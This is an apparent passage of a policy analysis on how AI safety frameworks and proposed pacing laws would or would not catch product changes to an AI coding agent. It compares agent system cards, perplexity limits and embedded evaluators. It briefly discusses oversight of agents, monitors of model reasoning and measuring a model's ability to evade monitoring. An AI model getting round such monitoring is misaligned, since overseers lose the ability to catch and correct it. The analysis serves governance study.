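Staufer and colleagues found separate system cards for only four of 30 agents, and they think an agent needs more than its model's card. Each agent's card would have to describe its planning, tools, memory and rules, and report tests of the finished product. Large companies could do this with fairly little extra work, since they already write cards for models. Smaller builders could describe their permissions and sandboxing, but few could run the tests for severe risks.

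A card describes a product on one date, and OpenAI didn't update its card for ChatGPT agent when the models behind the agent changed. A duty to publish one card at launch would not have covered any of the three releases of the coding assistant, because the assistant already existed. Companies would also have to update the card whenever the tools, memory or permissions changed, and the rule would need a list of named changes like the one above. With those updates, outsiders could see which features a company had tested and complain about the others, which they mostly can't do now.

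### What the graders look for

Organisations that grade the frameworks have paid little attention to product changes. The Future of Life Institute complains that the frameworks are too weak, but on other matters, such as thresholds and audits. In a post on Google DeepMind's framework, the GovAI researcher welcomes clearer rules for reassessment, but these cover new versions of a model rather than product changes. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, comes closer by considering how often they test and how they allow for post-training enhancements, though a company could do well on both without any rule for product launches. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the scorecard AI Lab Watch, asked Anthropic for a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, which would have caught product changes late but reliably.

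Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined one framework much more closely in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They sorted its clauses by who each one applies to and whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. They found that OpenAI's framework requests some evaluations but demands none, largely because the chief executive can proceed without the Safety Advisory Group. They don't discuss the clause on "significant new features".

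Two findings by Coggins and colleagues still matter for product changes. The framework gives low priority to 21 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they compared it with, including attacks on an AI system's own security and risks from several agents working together. Many of the problems that a new tool or a team of sub-agents could cause therefore fall outside the framework. If the chief executive can bypass a review, a better trigger might also not change what the company does.

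Their main conclusion depends partly on how they define a demand. One reason they find no demands in the framework is that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary policy could contain any. California's SB 53 now binds large developers to their published frameworks, though perhaps not to this one, because OpenAI designated its other framework under the law.

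### The pacing plans of late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He isn't an outside critic, but his plan could shape the next laws. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

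Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the proposed rules. One would require a company to assess risks each time it began training "a new frontier model" or deploying one internally. Another, a speed limit, would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. Because both rules apply only to new models, neither would cover a much better research scaffold built around a model that had finished its wait.

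Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The group estimates from its modelling that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. The estimate assumes a wait after every incremental improvement to a model from January 2027, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait, which the group thinks would add about two weeks of delay if the company kept it up. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would limit experiments with new scaffolds as well as new models, but it wouldn't affect a permission setting in a customer's coding assistant.

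Amodei's embedded evaluators could help more with product changes than either of his rules about new models. They would have roughly the same access as employees and could check whether safety practices work as the company describes. An evaluator might hear about a planned change to a default before launch and ask which assessment covered it. But the evaluators would have to use the company's own rules to judge what counted as a failure.

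One of Anthropic's own pacing measures also covers more than models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how the company allocates computing power, and how well it oversees its agents' actions. The oversight measure could get worse if staff loosened agents' permissions, even if the model stayed the same. It covers only agents on Anthropic's systems, so a customer's agents wouldn't affect it.

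### Why perplexity can't register a scaffold

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want limits, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They proposed that companies agree on successive limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

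Testers show the model a passage one token at a time and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The average gives the log-perplexity, also called the loss:

Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one. Better predictions give a lower log-perplexity. A model that gave two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 would have a log-perplexity of (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04.

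Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test set fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to commit to staying within a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

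The perplexity calculation doesn't involve a scaffold. The text is fixed, the model takes no actions, and the measurement uses the raw model before later training teaches it to solve problems or use tools. Pachocki notes that even letting a model reason step by step doesn't lower its perplexity. Adding a search tool to the test wouldn't make it capture a scaffold's effect, because the model might look up the passage it was supposed to predict. GPT-6 Astra therefore had a single perplexity score, even though it got 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in the other when ARC Prize tested it at low reasoning effort.

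Pachocki thinks most other methods only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so a limit on perplexity would also limit what any scaffold could draw on. This resembles the argument that a strong model test covers later products, and it needs the same safety margin. For the limit to work, models with similar perplexity would have to be similarly capable after companies had applied all the other methods.

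Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence that perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, doesn't reliably track capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises loss as a research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his figures for OpenAI's models on a general capability scale in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so perplexity misses some improvements from training as well as those from scaffolds.

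The other drawbacks Kaplan raises concern incentives. A company could easily adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which makes per-token averages hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Companies could avoid this by averaging over the characters of an agreed text. Pachocki also said the limits should use other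 measurements alongside perplexity, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), supports using perplexity as one of several metrics.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A better research scaffold could raise the last measure. The first two would reflect a product change only if testers measured them again with the new product. This doesn't make the pacing plans bad at their main purpose, slowing the arrival of much stronger models. But if a legislature used them as its only safety rules, product changes would get no more review than they do now.

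### The three releases again

The developer added memory to its coding assistant in February and background execution in April, and in June it let the assistant act without approval by default, all on the same model. The invented workload of 260 product changes a year gives a rough idea of how much work each proposal would have required. Suppose that 26 of those changes alter the assistant's affordances, including four large ones: these three releases and one other. Suppose also that the company trains two new frontier models.

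| Proposal | Would it have caught the three releases? | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every change in affordances | Yes, all three before launch | 26 |
| Named triggers | Yes, if the list includes memory, unattended runs and approvals | 4 |
| Dynamic safety case | Only where the case relied on something the release changed | Depends on the indicators |
| System card for each agent | Only if the company must update it | Up to 4 updates |
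| Risk assessment of each new frontier model | No | 2 |
| Perplexity limit | No | None for product changes |

If each audit were a full evaluation taking one team four weeks, 26 audits would take 104 team-weeks, or two teams working all year. Under Sharkey and colleagues' sliding scale, the 22 smaller changes might take two days each, which would bring the total to about 25 team-weeks, most of it for the four large changes. Auditing only in response to named triggers would take 16 team-weeks.

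The short list therefore takes the least staff time of the proposals that would reliably have caught all three releases. Adding a full test of the whole system every six months, in case something important wasn't on the list, would bring the total to six reviews and 24 team-weeks. The scaled-down audits would take almost as much time, so a company would have to choose between brief reviews of every small change and two full tests of the whole system. The half-yearly tests seem the better choice for this assistant, because its worst problem came from three features that each looked manageable alone.
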